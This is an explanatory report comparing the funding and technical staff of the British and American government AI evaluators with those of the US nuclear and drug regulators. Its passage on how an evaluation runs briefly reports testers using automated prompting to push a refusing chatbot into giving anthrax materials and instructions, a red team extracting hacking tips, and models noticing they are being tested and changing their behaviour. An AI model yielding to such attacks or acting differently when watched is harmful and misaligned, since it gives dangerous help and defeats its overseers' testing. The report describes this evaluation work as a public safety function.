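# Budgets and technical staff of government AI evaluators compared with nuclear and drug regulators

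## What do government AI evaluators do, and what would classifying a model add?

Government AI evaluators are public bodies that test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, for dangerous abilities such as helping someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. Britain and the United States set up theirs in 2023, and several other governments have followed, including those of Japan, France, Canada and Australia.

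These bodies test and advise, but the developer, the company that trained the model, decides whether to release it and what safeguards to put around it. Bills before the US Congress would shift part of that decision to the government. One way to do so is external classification, in which a public body would assign each model to a safety level that determines the safeguards it must have. Governments already make rulings of this kind about reactors and medicines. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration do this with thousands of staff, so they are a natural comparison for the money and people such work takes.

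### The British and American evaluators

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) at a summit in November 2023. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to ministers and has no founding statute. UK AISI describes itself on its website as a research organisation that tests leading models before release, informs policymakers, and funds or carries out research into making models safer. It has a little over 100 technical staff.

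Developers give UK AISI access to unreleased models voluntarily. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. In September 2026, they report, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. The British government still treats testing as voluntary. In a December 2026 statement published by 10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute’s help with independent evaluation.

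The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory inside the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* renamed it and gave it new tasks. CAISI was to sign voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and assess foreign models, including for hidden backdoors. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, according to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. But it still lacked permanent legal standing, according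 to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Lawmakers had drafted bills to provide it, but Congress had not passed any. This helps explain how a secretary of commerce could rename the centre and change its tasks by press release.

### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation begins when the developer gives testers a way to query the model, ideally before release. NIST reports that developers often supply CAISI with a version whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, because refusals can hide what the model is capable of. UK AISI's researchers receive no information about how developers train and build the top models, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

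The team then picks a risk domain and finds tasks that can stand in for real harm. One of UK AISI's cyberattack tasks is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Chemical and biological weapons require different specialists, as do tests of whether a model can copy itself or evade control. A body that adds a domain therefore has to add people who know the subject.

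The next step is elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools and settings under which a model shows its full capability. Bad elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers wrote a clumsy prompt, supplied poor tools or stopped too early, and they cannot tell which from the score alone.

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so testers run each task many times, mostly with software. UK AISI wrote Inspect, an open-source program for this, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri say several other national institutes now use. Testers also automate tests of safeguards. The New York Times watched four UK AISI testers ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a set of instructions. The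 testers' red team, a group that plays the attacker, had also needed only about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

The network attack measures what a model can do, while the anthrax exercise measures how well the developer's safeguards block access to an ability. A body that classified models would need the first kind of test to set a model's level and the second to check whether the developer has met that level's requirements.

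After the runs, people read the transcripts, which are full records of what the model wrote and did. A run can fail because a tool crashed, or succeed because the model found a shortcut around the task. The model may also have recognised that it was being tested and changed its behaviour, which UK AISI studies as a separate research problem. Software can sort the transcripts, but a person still has to judge the unusual ones.

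After testing a model, UK AISI shares its results with the developer, which responds and tries to fix the faults. UK AISI also works with Britain's national security agencies, while CAISI draws in experts from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, which it convenes. UK AISI keeps much of its research private but releases some results quickly. It published findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it in April 2026. The institute's directors also brief ministers, as they did in November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The evaluation ends with this reporting, and the developer may then delay the model, strengthen it or release it unchanged.

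### Safety levels and who assigns them

The idea of a safety level comes from biology. Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, from level 1 for microbes that do not make healthy adults ill to level 4 for agents such as the Ebola virus, and each level has its own rules on airlocks, clothing, training and waste. Anthropic borrowed the scheme in 2023 for its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined a series of AI Safety Levels. OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of dangerous capability it tracks.

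US federal guidance names the biosafety level for handling Ebola, so a laboratory does not have to work it out. That feature did not carry over to AI, where developers write their own thresholds and decide whether their own models have crossed them. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra in *Path to Astra* as its first model at the Critical level for cyber capability, and began a limited release within days.

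Outsiders did contribute evidence. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that, before releasing Fable 5, it spent thousands of hours testing the safety systems with the US government, UK AISI and others. The company still weighed that evidence and announced the result. This doesn't mean that either determination was wrong, but the Mythos 5 judgement looks fairly close, and a company with a product to sell made it. Sunak says in The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Developers also use different scales, so nobody can compare two companies' models by their levels alone.

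### What classification adds to testing

The US government has already forced a frontier model off the market without a system for classifying models. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's account, relayed by Aydoğan Ağlarcı, officials did not explain their concern in detail in the letter and described one limited way around the safeguards only orally. Anthropic replied that other public models had the same capability. The government lifted the restrictions about two and a half weeks later (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), an outcome that Bove (2026) called a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. A government can therefore bind a developer at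 short notice, but Anthropic had no published rule against which to check the order.

Ten days before that directive, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which contains the closest thing American policy has to external classification. Under section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order attaches almost no duties to the category and states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026)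 warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or if the review period proves too short.

The threshold itself is classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official both sets the standard and rules on which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing in August, but even that was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

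A working system of external classification would have to do five things that a testing institute can leave undone, and each takes staff.

An agency that classifies models would make binding decisions. A developer that stands to lose a product launch may well challenge a decision, so the evidence would have to hold up in court. The agency would need fuller records than a research team usually keeps, lawyers to draft the decision, and inspectors to check afterwards that the developer has put the required safeguards in place.

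The reviewing body would also work to a deadline. The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, with a possible extension of 30 more, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Deployment would generally depend on the developer carrying out the agency's recommendations, but the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Under a rule like that, a shortage of reviewers would allow models to be deployed before their reviews were finished. Since developers choose their own release dates, the reviewing body would need enough staff for its busiest month, not just for an average one.

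Classifying models would also require a written standard. Someone would have to define each level precisely enough for two teams to classify the same model the same way, consult on the definitions, and revise them as models improve. UK AISI has begun related work, since 10 Downing Street has promised that it will publish details of new international standards for discussion.

Re-examination may turn out to be the largest of the five. The Gottheimer and Lawler bill would require a new review after any substantial modification, so someone would first have to decide which modifications are substantial. A model can also become more dangerous without any change by its developer, if users find better tools or prompts for it. The workload therefore depends on the number of models in use as well as the number of new ones.

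Finally, developers need to be able to appeal to people who did not make the original decision. Anthropic's draft bill would involve a judge from the start. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model, and could ask only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

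The same draft would hand the testing to private evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the developers, provided the payment did not depend on the result. That would move many of the technical staff off the public payroll. Gottheimer opposes relying on outsiders because, he argues, they lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviewers. The number of staff a government evaluator needs depends largely on this choice, because running every test takes far more people than ruling on other people's evidence. Congress had not settled the question by the end of 2026. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still under revision at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

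### Two regulators that make binding decisions

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian reactors and nuclear materials in the United States. Congress created it as an independent agency in 1974, and no company may run a commercial reactor without its licence. The applicant submits a safety analysis. NRC staff check it against published regulations and, where they doubt it, do their own calculations. A reactor's first licence lasts up to 40 years. During that time, the owner must apply for an amendment before making certain changes, NRC inspectors work full time at the plant, and the commission can order a shutdown. Parties can take a licence dispute to a board of administrative judges and later to a federal court.

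The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates food, medical devices and much else, but its prescription drug programme is the closest parallel. A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA has approved it as safe and effective for a stated use. The agency aims to finish a standard review of a novel drug in ten months and a priority review in six, counted from the end of a 60-day check that the application is complete. If the review runs late, the drug stays off the market, the reverse of what the American AI Security Act would provide. Companies must apply again for new uses and major manufacturing changes, and they can dispute a refusal. FDA reviewers mostly rely on trials that the applicant designed and paid for, and do not repeat them. UK AISI and CAISI produce much of their evidence themselves, so staff per product is only a rough comparison.

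### How to read the budget figures

Regulators count staff in full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is one year of full-time work, so two people who each work half the year count as one. FTE figures usually leave out contractors. UK AISI's figure of about a hundred technical staff is a headcount, not an FTE count.

These bodies get their money mainly from appropriations, which a legislature grants from general taxation, and user fees, which regulated companies pay towards the cost of regulating them. Drug companies pay user fees to the FDA, and reactor owners pay them to the NRC. UK AISI and CAISI are funded with public money. Agencies do not always get new funds when they are given new duties. The Congressional Research Service observes that Executive Order 14409 relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear how agencies will pay for some of what it requires.

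A budget figure for a United States agency may also be the amount the agency requested, the amount Congress enacted, or the amount the agency spent. Congress may enact more or less than the agency requests, and the agency may spend the money over more than one year. In its *Congressional Budget Justification* (2026), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requests $892.3 million and 2,606 FTE for fiscal year 2027. That is $79.1 million and 196 FTE less than Congress enacted for fiscal 2026, which puts the enacted figures at about $971.5 million and 2,802 FTE. Comparing the two years without labeling the figures as requested and enacted would make the NRC's proposed cut look like one Congress had already made.

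British figures need the same care. The government announces money in budgets and spending reviews, Parliament votes it to departments, and the departments' accounts later show what they spent. The additional £120 million for UK AISI in October 2026, reported in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, was an announcement, the first of these stages. The fiscal years also differ. The US federal year runs from October to September and is named for the year in which it ends, while the British year runs from April to March.

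## How much money and how many technical staff do the UK and US evaluators have?

UK AISI says it has about £66 million a year and a little over 100 technical staff. CAISI had up to $10 million from Congress in fiscal 2026, or about $15 million including a loan from another government fund. It probably employs 20 to 35 people, but this is an estimate because neither NIST's budget briefings nor the press coverage of CAISI's funding gives a headcount.

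Published figures for CAISI's fiscal 2026 funding range from $10 million to $55 million. The best-known figure for UK AISI, £360 million, is a total for an unstated number of years.

### Britain's £100 million, £360 million and £66 million

In 2023 the British government set up a taskforce on frontier AI with an initial £100 million. The taskforce began work in late June, 11 weeks before it published its first progress report on 7 September, according to the AI Security Institute. It became the institute that November. In May 2026 The New York Times put the government's backing at £360 million, or about $480 million, without saying what period that covered.

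The AI Security Institute's website gives an annual figure of £66 million, plus long-term commitments that it does not specify. The page is undated, but it links to the institute's Frontier AI Trends Report, first published in December 2025, and names Adam Beaumont as interim director. He held that post when The New York Times visited in May 2026, and by November other directors were signing the institute's letters. The £66 million is therefore most likely for the British financial year 2025–26 or 2026–27.

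A large part of the £360 million, probably £160 million or more, appears to be money promised for later years. About three years passed between the start of the taskforce and the newspaper's report, and three years at £66 million a year comes to just under £200 million. The institute almost certainly spent less than £66 million in its first year, when it had about 30 researchers. The first £100 million plus four years at £66 million makes £364 million, which is close to the total but may be a coincidence. Without a document that states the period the £360 million covers, dividing it into an annual figure would be guesswork.

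The New York Times compared the £360 million with the $10 million that CAISI was due to receive "this year", which makes the British body's budget look 48 times as large. At the newspaper's exchange rate, the British body's annual £66 million is about $88 million, so the annual ratio is roughly nine to one. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's allocation at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget. That is close enough to be mildly reassuring, though the reporter may well have used the same web page.

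Even the £66 million figure is for funding, and actual spending could be lower. As a directorate, the institute has no accounts of its own, so its spending is included in those of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. If it left posts vacant and spent £55 million, an outsider would have trouble noticing.

Ministers announced an additional £120 million in October 2026. This would raise the annual budget to about £106 million if spread over three years, or nearly triple that year's budget if spent in one.

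Some of the institute's money also goes to outside researchers. It says it can mobilise more than £15 million in grants. In October 2024 it invited applications for grants of up to £200,000 each to study how AI affects wider society, and it announced 20 awards the following April, so that round cost at most £4 million. Its larger Alignment Project pays for research into making models behave as their makers intend. In February 2026 the institute named the first 60 projects and put total funding at £27 million, but that includes contributions from partner organisations, so not all of it is British public money. Alignment research may be well worth funding, but these grants don't help anyone decide what level the next model belongs at. The budget for testing is therefore smaller than £66 million, though the institute doesn't say by how much.

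### What the hundred technical staff do

UK AISI grew quickly from a very small base. By the end of October 2023 it had tripled the capacity of its research team, though it did not give the starting size. It added 23 researchers between then and February 2024. In May 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco and said its technical team had more than 30 people. It now puts the team at "100+", so the team roughly tripled again in about two years.

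Both of the later figures are on the institute's website. A page that lists news up to February 2026 still includes the phrase "recruited over 30 technical staff", although that number was nearly two years old by then. The "100+" could also be out of date. If so, the true number is probably higher, since the institute was still hiring in August 2026.

The New York Times, however, reported that the institute had "roughly 100 employees" in all. The institute counts its 100 technical staff separately from its policy, operations and strategy teams, so the two figures cannot both be exact. Most likely, the newspaper took the technical figure for the whole workforce or rounded down a total somewhat above 100. The institute's own count deserves more trust here because the institute specifies which staff it includes.

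The total number of staff is harder to estimate. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, uses a ratio of six to ten technical staff per support worker, which it says is in line with UK AISI and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates models. At that ratio, 100 technical staff would have 10 to 17 support workers, for a total of about 110 to 117. But IFP counts only leadership, operations and briefing staff as support, and UK AISI also has policy and strategy staff, so its total could be higher than 117.

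Not all technical staff test models either. Of the seven research areas the institute lists as examples, four (cyber misuse, safeguards, autonomy and human influence) mostly involve measuring what models can do or how well their protections hold. The other three (alignment, control and societal resilience) are mostly about remedies. If every team were the same size, a little over half of the technical staff would be doing the kind of work that classification needs. But the teams probably differ in size, and the list leaves out chemical and biological weapons, which the institute also tests for.

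The AI Security Institute's August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, shows how hard it would be to separate testers from other technical staff, even within one team. The Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team tests frontier models before release and builds the tests, which include simulated networks for a model to attack and sets of hacking puzzles. It also does research, such as a study of how far the best openly downloadable models lag behind the frontier on cyber skills. The same people may do all of this in a single month. The advertised job is to plan and track the team's projects, but its pay includes a technical allowance, so the institute may count some programme managers as technical staff. The number of people who could start testing a new model tomorrow is likely to be well under 100.

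### Why CAISI has three budgets for one year

Congress set CAISI's funding for fiscal 2026 in a January 2026 spending bill. The statement accompanying the bill, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, directs "no less than $55,000,000" to NIST's research and measurement work on AI, and up to $10 million to expanding NIST's efforts through CAISI.

The $55 million is therefore for AI work across NIST. NIST (2026) divides its AI programme between CAISI and its Information Technology Laboratory, which has its own AI staff and projects. ARI (2026), a letter to House appropriators from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other signatories, also describes the money as $55 million for NIST's AI work, including $10 million for CAISI. Giving $55 million as CAISI's budget overstates it by at least $45 million.

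Congress set a minimum for NIST's AI work and a maximum for CAISI's share, so NIST could comply and still spend less than $10 million on the centre. NIST's spending plan was still under review in the executive branch in late March, almost halfway through the fiscal year, according to *NIST Budget Update*, a briefing by the heads of NIST's budget office and its policy and planning office (Gates and Szakal, 2026).

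The $15 million figure comes from IFP, which adds $5 million from a loan to the centre's appropriation. The Technology Modernization Fund, which lends federal agencies money for technology projects, provided $10 million over fiscal 2025 and 2026, and IFP assigns about half to each year. The fund made the loan before the centre took its present name and tasks, and for a narrower purpose that included testing models for dual-use capabilities (those with both peaceful and harmful uses). IFP counts the money because that work overlaps with what CAISI does now. This seems fair for estimating how much the centre could spend in fiscal 2026, but the total would be a misleading baseline for later years, since the loan money ran only to September 2026 and agencies normally have to repay the fund.

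Congress granted CAISI $10 million, but CAISI had $15 million available. Congress also granted it $10 million in each of the two previous fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026).

The Biden administration had tried to increase this funding. NIST (2024) requested $47.7 million and 44 positions for AI research, testing and standards across the agency in its fiscal 2025 budget submission. Congress then gave NIST's laboratories $857.2 million, the same amount as the year before, which left no new money for the plan. For fiscal 2026, Congress cut the laboratories' funding to $843.9 million.

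NIST could in principle give CAISI more money from its own budget. IFP argues that the agency's leaders have wide discretion over the account that pays for the laboratories. One per cent of $843.9 million is $8.4 million, which would nearly double CAISI's appropriation. But Congress capped CAISI's share, and Federal Budget IQ reports that agencies need the appropriations committees' approval before they shift money between listed programmes. A transfer on that scale would probably need approval from the committees that set the cap.

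### The request for fiscal 2027

The Trump administration asked for an increase from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027, according to NIST's budget office in the Gates and Szakal briefing of June 2026. IFP gives the request as $27 million, made up of an $11 million base and a $16 million expansion. The budget office's figure is preferable because that office prepares the budget, but the difference is too small to change any comparison. The office's base is $1 million above the amount in the congressional statement, perhaps because it includes inflation adjustments or a little money from elsewhere in NIST.

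The administration wanted the expansion to pay for testing commercial models for cyber, chemical and biological threats, analyzing leading Chinese models, and assessing AI progress. IFP points out that officials wrote the request before the releases of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made cyberattacks a much more pressing concern.

The request that included CAISI's increase would have cut NIST's laboratory funding by $114.7 million, to $729.2 million. House appropriators proposed slightly less in their markup, $725.4 million. An extra $17 million for CAISI would therefore have to come out of other laboratory programmes, each with its own supporters.

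The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its bill on 12 November. The accompanying summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, proposes $1.1 billion for NIST, compared with the $854 million the White House requested. It mentions AI among the fields the money supports but has no separate line for CAISI.

None of this had become law when the fiscal year began on 1 October 2026. Congress had passed no regular appropriations bill by then, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). A continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps funding at about the previous year's level, covered the government until 11 December. In mid-November the chair of the Senate committee, Susan Collins, had not announced whether it would meet to debate its bills, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space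 Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

In practice, this left CAISI with roughly a third less to spend than the year before. It began fiscal 2027 with an appropriation of about $10 million and no more money from the loan, while the administration was asking Congress to nearly triple its budget. In November, the Associated Press still reported its allocation as $10 million a year.

Other members of Congress tried to settle the centre's funding through a law that would make the centre permanent. A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, which the House science committee approved unanimously in June, would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call (2026). An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The amount is $8 million below the administration's request. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin,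 said he supported a higher figure, and Obernolte thinks the centre needs close to $100 million. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that a broader AI bill Obernolte co-wrote would provide that sum annually from 2027 to 2029. Republicans hoped to pass the broader bill in the House before Democrats took control of the chamber on 3 January 2027.

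### An estimate of CAISI's headcount

NIST describes CAISI's teams as small, with offices in Washington and San Francisco, but gives no number on its careers page. The budget allows a rough estimate of staff numbers. IFP puts the full yearly cost of one employee at about $350,000, including benefits and the cost of running the agency around them. It adds 10 per cent for other overheads, and to that subtotal adds 10 per cent for contracts and grants and 8 per cent for computing. The total per employee is $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18, or about $454,000 a year.

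At that rate, $10 million supports 22 people and $15 million supports 33. These totals include administrators as well as engineers, because IFP applies the same cost to both. With IFP's ratio of six to ten technical workers per support worker, CAISI would have between 19 and 30 technical staff.

The estimate could be too low, because another agency may pay some of the centre's staff, who would then not appear in its budget. It could also be too high. NIST's fiscal 2025 request came to more than $1 million per position because it also covered research and equipment, and at that rate $15 million would support only 14 people. CAISI had completed 40 or more evaluations by May 2026, which would be a lot for so small a group, though some may have been brief. A figure in the twenties or low thirties seems reasonable, but it could easily change by ten if a staff list became available.

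As in Britain, not all of CAISI's staff test models. In March 2026, its chief of staff, Andrew Kane, presented NIST's advisory committee with five areas of focus, including spreading the use of AI through the American economy, shaping international conditions in favour of American AI, and tracking competition with China. CAISI also has far fewer staff in total than its British counterpart.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, the Associated Press reports. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then the head of NIST has also been acting director. The Associated Press mentions other departures without saying how many. In an organisation of about 30 people, five resignations would remove a sixth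 of the staff, and perhaps everyone who knew a particular risk domain.

### Help from other American agencies

CAISI's budget leaves out some of the people who work on its evaluations. Members of the TRAINS Taskforce come from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA, and the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the group was still expanding in May 2026. Its members are employed by their own agencies, so if a nuclear specialist from the Energy Department spends a month on an AI test, that month's salary probably comes from the department's budget rather than CAISI's.

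Other agencies' help matters most for weapons tests. Usefully testing whether a model can help build a nuclear device requires somebody who knows how to build one, and much of that knowledge is secret. The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, already employs such people. IFP expects CAISI to develop its chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosives tests with the Energy and Homeland Security departments, so it lowers its estimate of the staff CAISI needs. Intelligence agencies can tell CAISI how foreign governments and companies are using models.

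IFP lists ways to extend this help until Congress provides more money. Other agencies could buy evaluations from CAISI under the Economy Act, which lets one part of the government pay another for work. They could also lend staff to CAISI and keep paying them (a non-reimbursable detail). CAISI's budget would include income from evaluations but would not reflect the lent staff, even though they might add several experts. IFP considers both measures too piecemeal to sustain even a minimal version of the centre.

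These agencies' contributions make the total American effort larger than $10 million or $15 million, perhaps considerably so, but nobody has published the number of staff hours involved. To some extent, UK AISI's budget also understates the British effort, because the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and other security bodies that have their own budgets. But UK AISI has enough staff of its own to cover several risk domains, which CAISI would struggle to do with 30 people. If the Energy Department needed its specialists back for other work, CAISI could very quickly lose its capacity to test for nuclear risks.

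### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Two White House initiatives in the autumn of 2026 could have changed CAISI's role or funding. On 29 September several AI companies signed a voluntary accord to arrange internal and external reviews of their work. On 4 October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and by mid-October the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

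Neither initiative came with a published budget for the centre. The Associated Press reported that the administration has not explained how it will monitor whether companies carry out the accord. In the same article, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role government testing would play if companies set up their own evaluation systems or hired outsiders.

The Super Intelligence Force's job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers and others. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the federal personnel office and the Pentagon's research chief as members alongside Clayton. None of the four works for the Commerce Department, where CAISI sits. Their first task is a report on the risks and opportunities of AI, due within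 120 days, according to Engadget's *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The report might recommend more money for testing, but the Force cannot appropriate it.

CAISI's chain of command has changed more than its budget. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. That would be a tenth of the centre's staff if it has about 30. The three would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, described a looser arrangement in which the centre's officials had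 been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings the industry disliked. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more funding. By November there was no sign of the extra funding. CAISI had also stopped publishing its research, which prompted questions from Congress in August. Without those publications, people outside the government can't easily judge what the centre achieves with its money.

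### The two bodies side by side

Staff figures for UK AISI are headcounts, and those for CAISI are estimates in full-time equivalents.

| Body | Year | Annual money | Technical staff | Total staff | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | May 2024 | No annual figure; initial £100m from 2023 | More than 30 | Unknown | AI Security Institute | High for technical staff |
| UK AISI | 2025–26 or 2026–27 | £66m (stated funding) | 100+ | At least 110 to 117 (estimate) | AI Security Institute; ratio from IFP | Fairly high for money and technical staff; low for total |
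| CAISI | Fiscal 2025 | $10m, plus about $5m of the loan | Unknown | Unknown | FedScoop; IFP | Medium |
| CAISI | Fiscal 2026 | Up to $10m (enacted); about $15m with the loan | 19 to 30 (estimate) | 22 to 33 (estimate) | Federal Budget IQ; IFP | High for the appropriation; low for staff |
| CAISI | Fiscal 2027 | $28.0m (requested); about $10m a year under the continuing resolution | Unknown | Unknown | Gates and Szakal; Associated Press | High for the request; final amount unsettled in mid-November 2026 |

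## How many staff do the nuclear and drug regulators have for each reactor and each drug application?

The NRC has about 18 full-time-equivalent staff for each operating power reactor in the United States, and the FDA has about 43 for each new-drug application it receives in a year. These figures overstate the size of the team working on each reactor or application, because the NRC's 18 include accountants and computer staff, and most of the FDA's 43 work on trial plans, manufacturing changes and medicines already on sale. Reviewing a single novel drug takes about four staff-years.

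### Counting NRC staff per reactor

Congress gave the NRC a budget of $971.5 million and 2,802 FTE for fiscal 2026. The NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* forecasts about 95 power reactors in the country in fiscal 2027. Dividing the whole agency's staff and budget by 95 gives 29.5 FTE and $10.2 million per reactor.

That figure is too high, because a large part of the NRC has little to do with reactors already in operation. Some 463 FTE regulate nuclear materials and waste, which covers hospitals and factories that use radioactive sources, fuel plants, spent fuel storage, and old sites that owners are dismantling. Another 317 work on reactors that companies want to build. The inspector general, who audits the agency, has 68, and 574 provide corporate support such as computing, finance, personnel and legal advice.

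The remaining 1,380 FTE and $411.6 million are in the budget line for operating reactors, which works out to 14.5 FTE and $4.3 million per reactor. That line excludes corporate support, such as computing and payroll. In its full-cost table, the NRC assigns 367 FTE and $197.4 million of this support to operating reactors, which brings the total to 1,747 FTE and $609.0 million, or 18.4 FTE and $6.4 million per reactor. Including support raises the budget by 48 per cent but the staff by only 27 per cent, probably because so much of the support budget goes on computer systems.

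| NRC, fiscal 2026 enacted | FTE | Money | FTE per reactor | Money per reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole agency | 2,802 | $971.5m | 29.5 | $10.2m |
| Operating-reactor line | 1,380 | $411.6m | 14.5 | $4.3m |
| Operating-reactor line with corporate support | 1,747 | $609.0m | 18.4 | $6.4m |

The 14.5 figure better measures how many people work on reactors, but 18.4 is fairer for comparison with the FDA, because the FDA's count also includes shared staff, such as procurement and computing staff.

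The operating-reactor line also covers 29 research reactors and other facilities that generate no electricity, such as plants that make medical isotopes. Including them in the reactor count would cut the ratio from 14.5 to 11.1, but they need far less attention than a power station. The NRC plans to assign them 30 FTE in fiscal 2027, or about one each. Excluding those staff would lower the ratio only to about 14.2.

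These are also the posts that Congress funded, and the NRC may not fill them all. In fiscal 2025, it used 1,453 of the 1,498 FTE funded in the operating-reactor budget line.

### What they do

Oversight takes the most staff, with 485 FTE in fiscal 2026, or about five per reactor. Inspectors check that each plant keeps to its licence. The NRC rates the plant on their findings and on performance figures that the owner reports. Some inspections are mock attacks, in which a team with laser-tag equipment tries to get past the guards. The owner must show that the plant can withstand a set of hypothetical threats, which the NRC keeps revising based on intelligence about real ones.

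Licensing takes 325 FTE because the owners of these reactors keep applying to amend their existing licences. The NRC expected 562 requests for licence amendments and exemptions in fiscal 2026, about six per reactor. A request might concern digital controls, a new type of fuel or a higher power output. The agency also licenses control-room operators and plans to use 40 FTE to examine them in fiscal 2027.

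A further 99 FTE do research, for example on earthquakes, fire, ageing metal and human error. They also maintain the computer models the NRC uses to check owners' safety calculations. Without these models, the licensing staff would have to take more of those calculations on trust. Supervisors and support staff within the line account for 314 FTE, and the rest handle emergencies, training, rulemaking and international work.

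The NRC's work on new reactors is closer to approving a new product, and the budget is detailed enough to calculate staff per application. For fiscal 2027 the agency requested 49 FTE to review seven applications for construction permits, an average of seven each. It requested 15 FTE to certify one small reactor design, 14 for one combined licence to build and operate, and 18 for talks with 13 companies that had not yet applied. An 18-month review at seven FTE would take 10.5 staff-years, not counting supervisors and research.

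The NRC has more than four times as many full-time-equivalent staff for operating reactors as for new ones. Its workload depends mostly on how many reactors are running, and would continue even if nobody applied to build another.

### Resident inspectors

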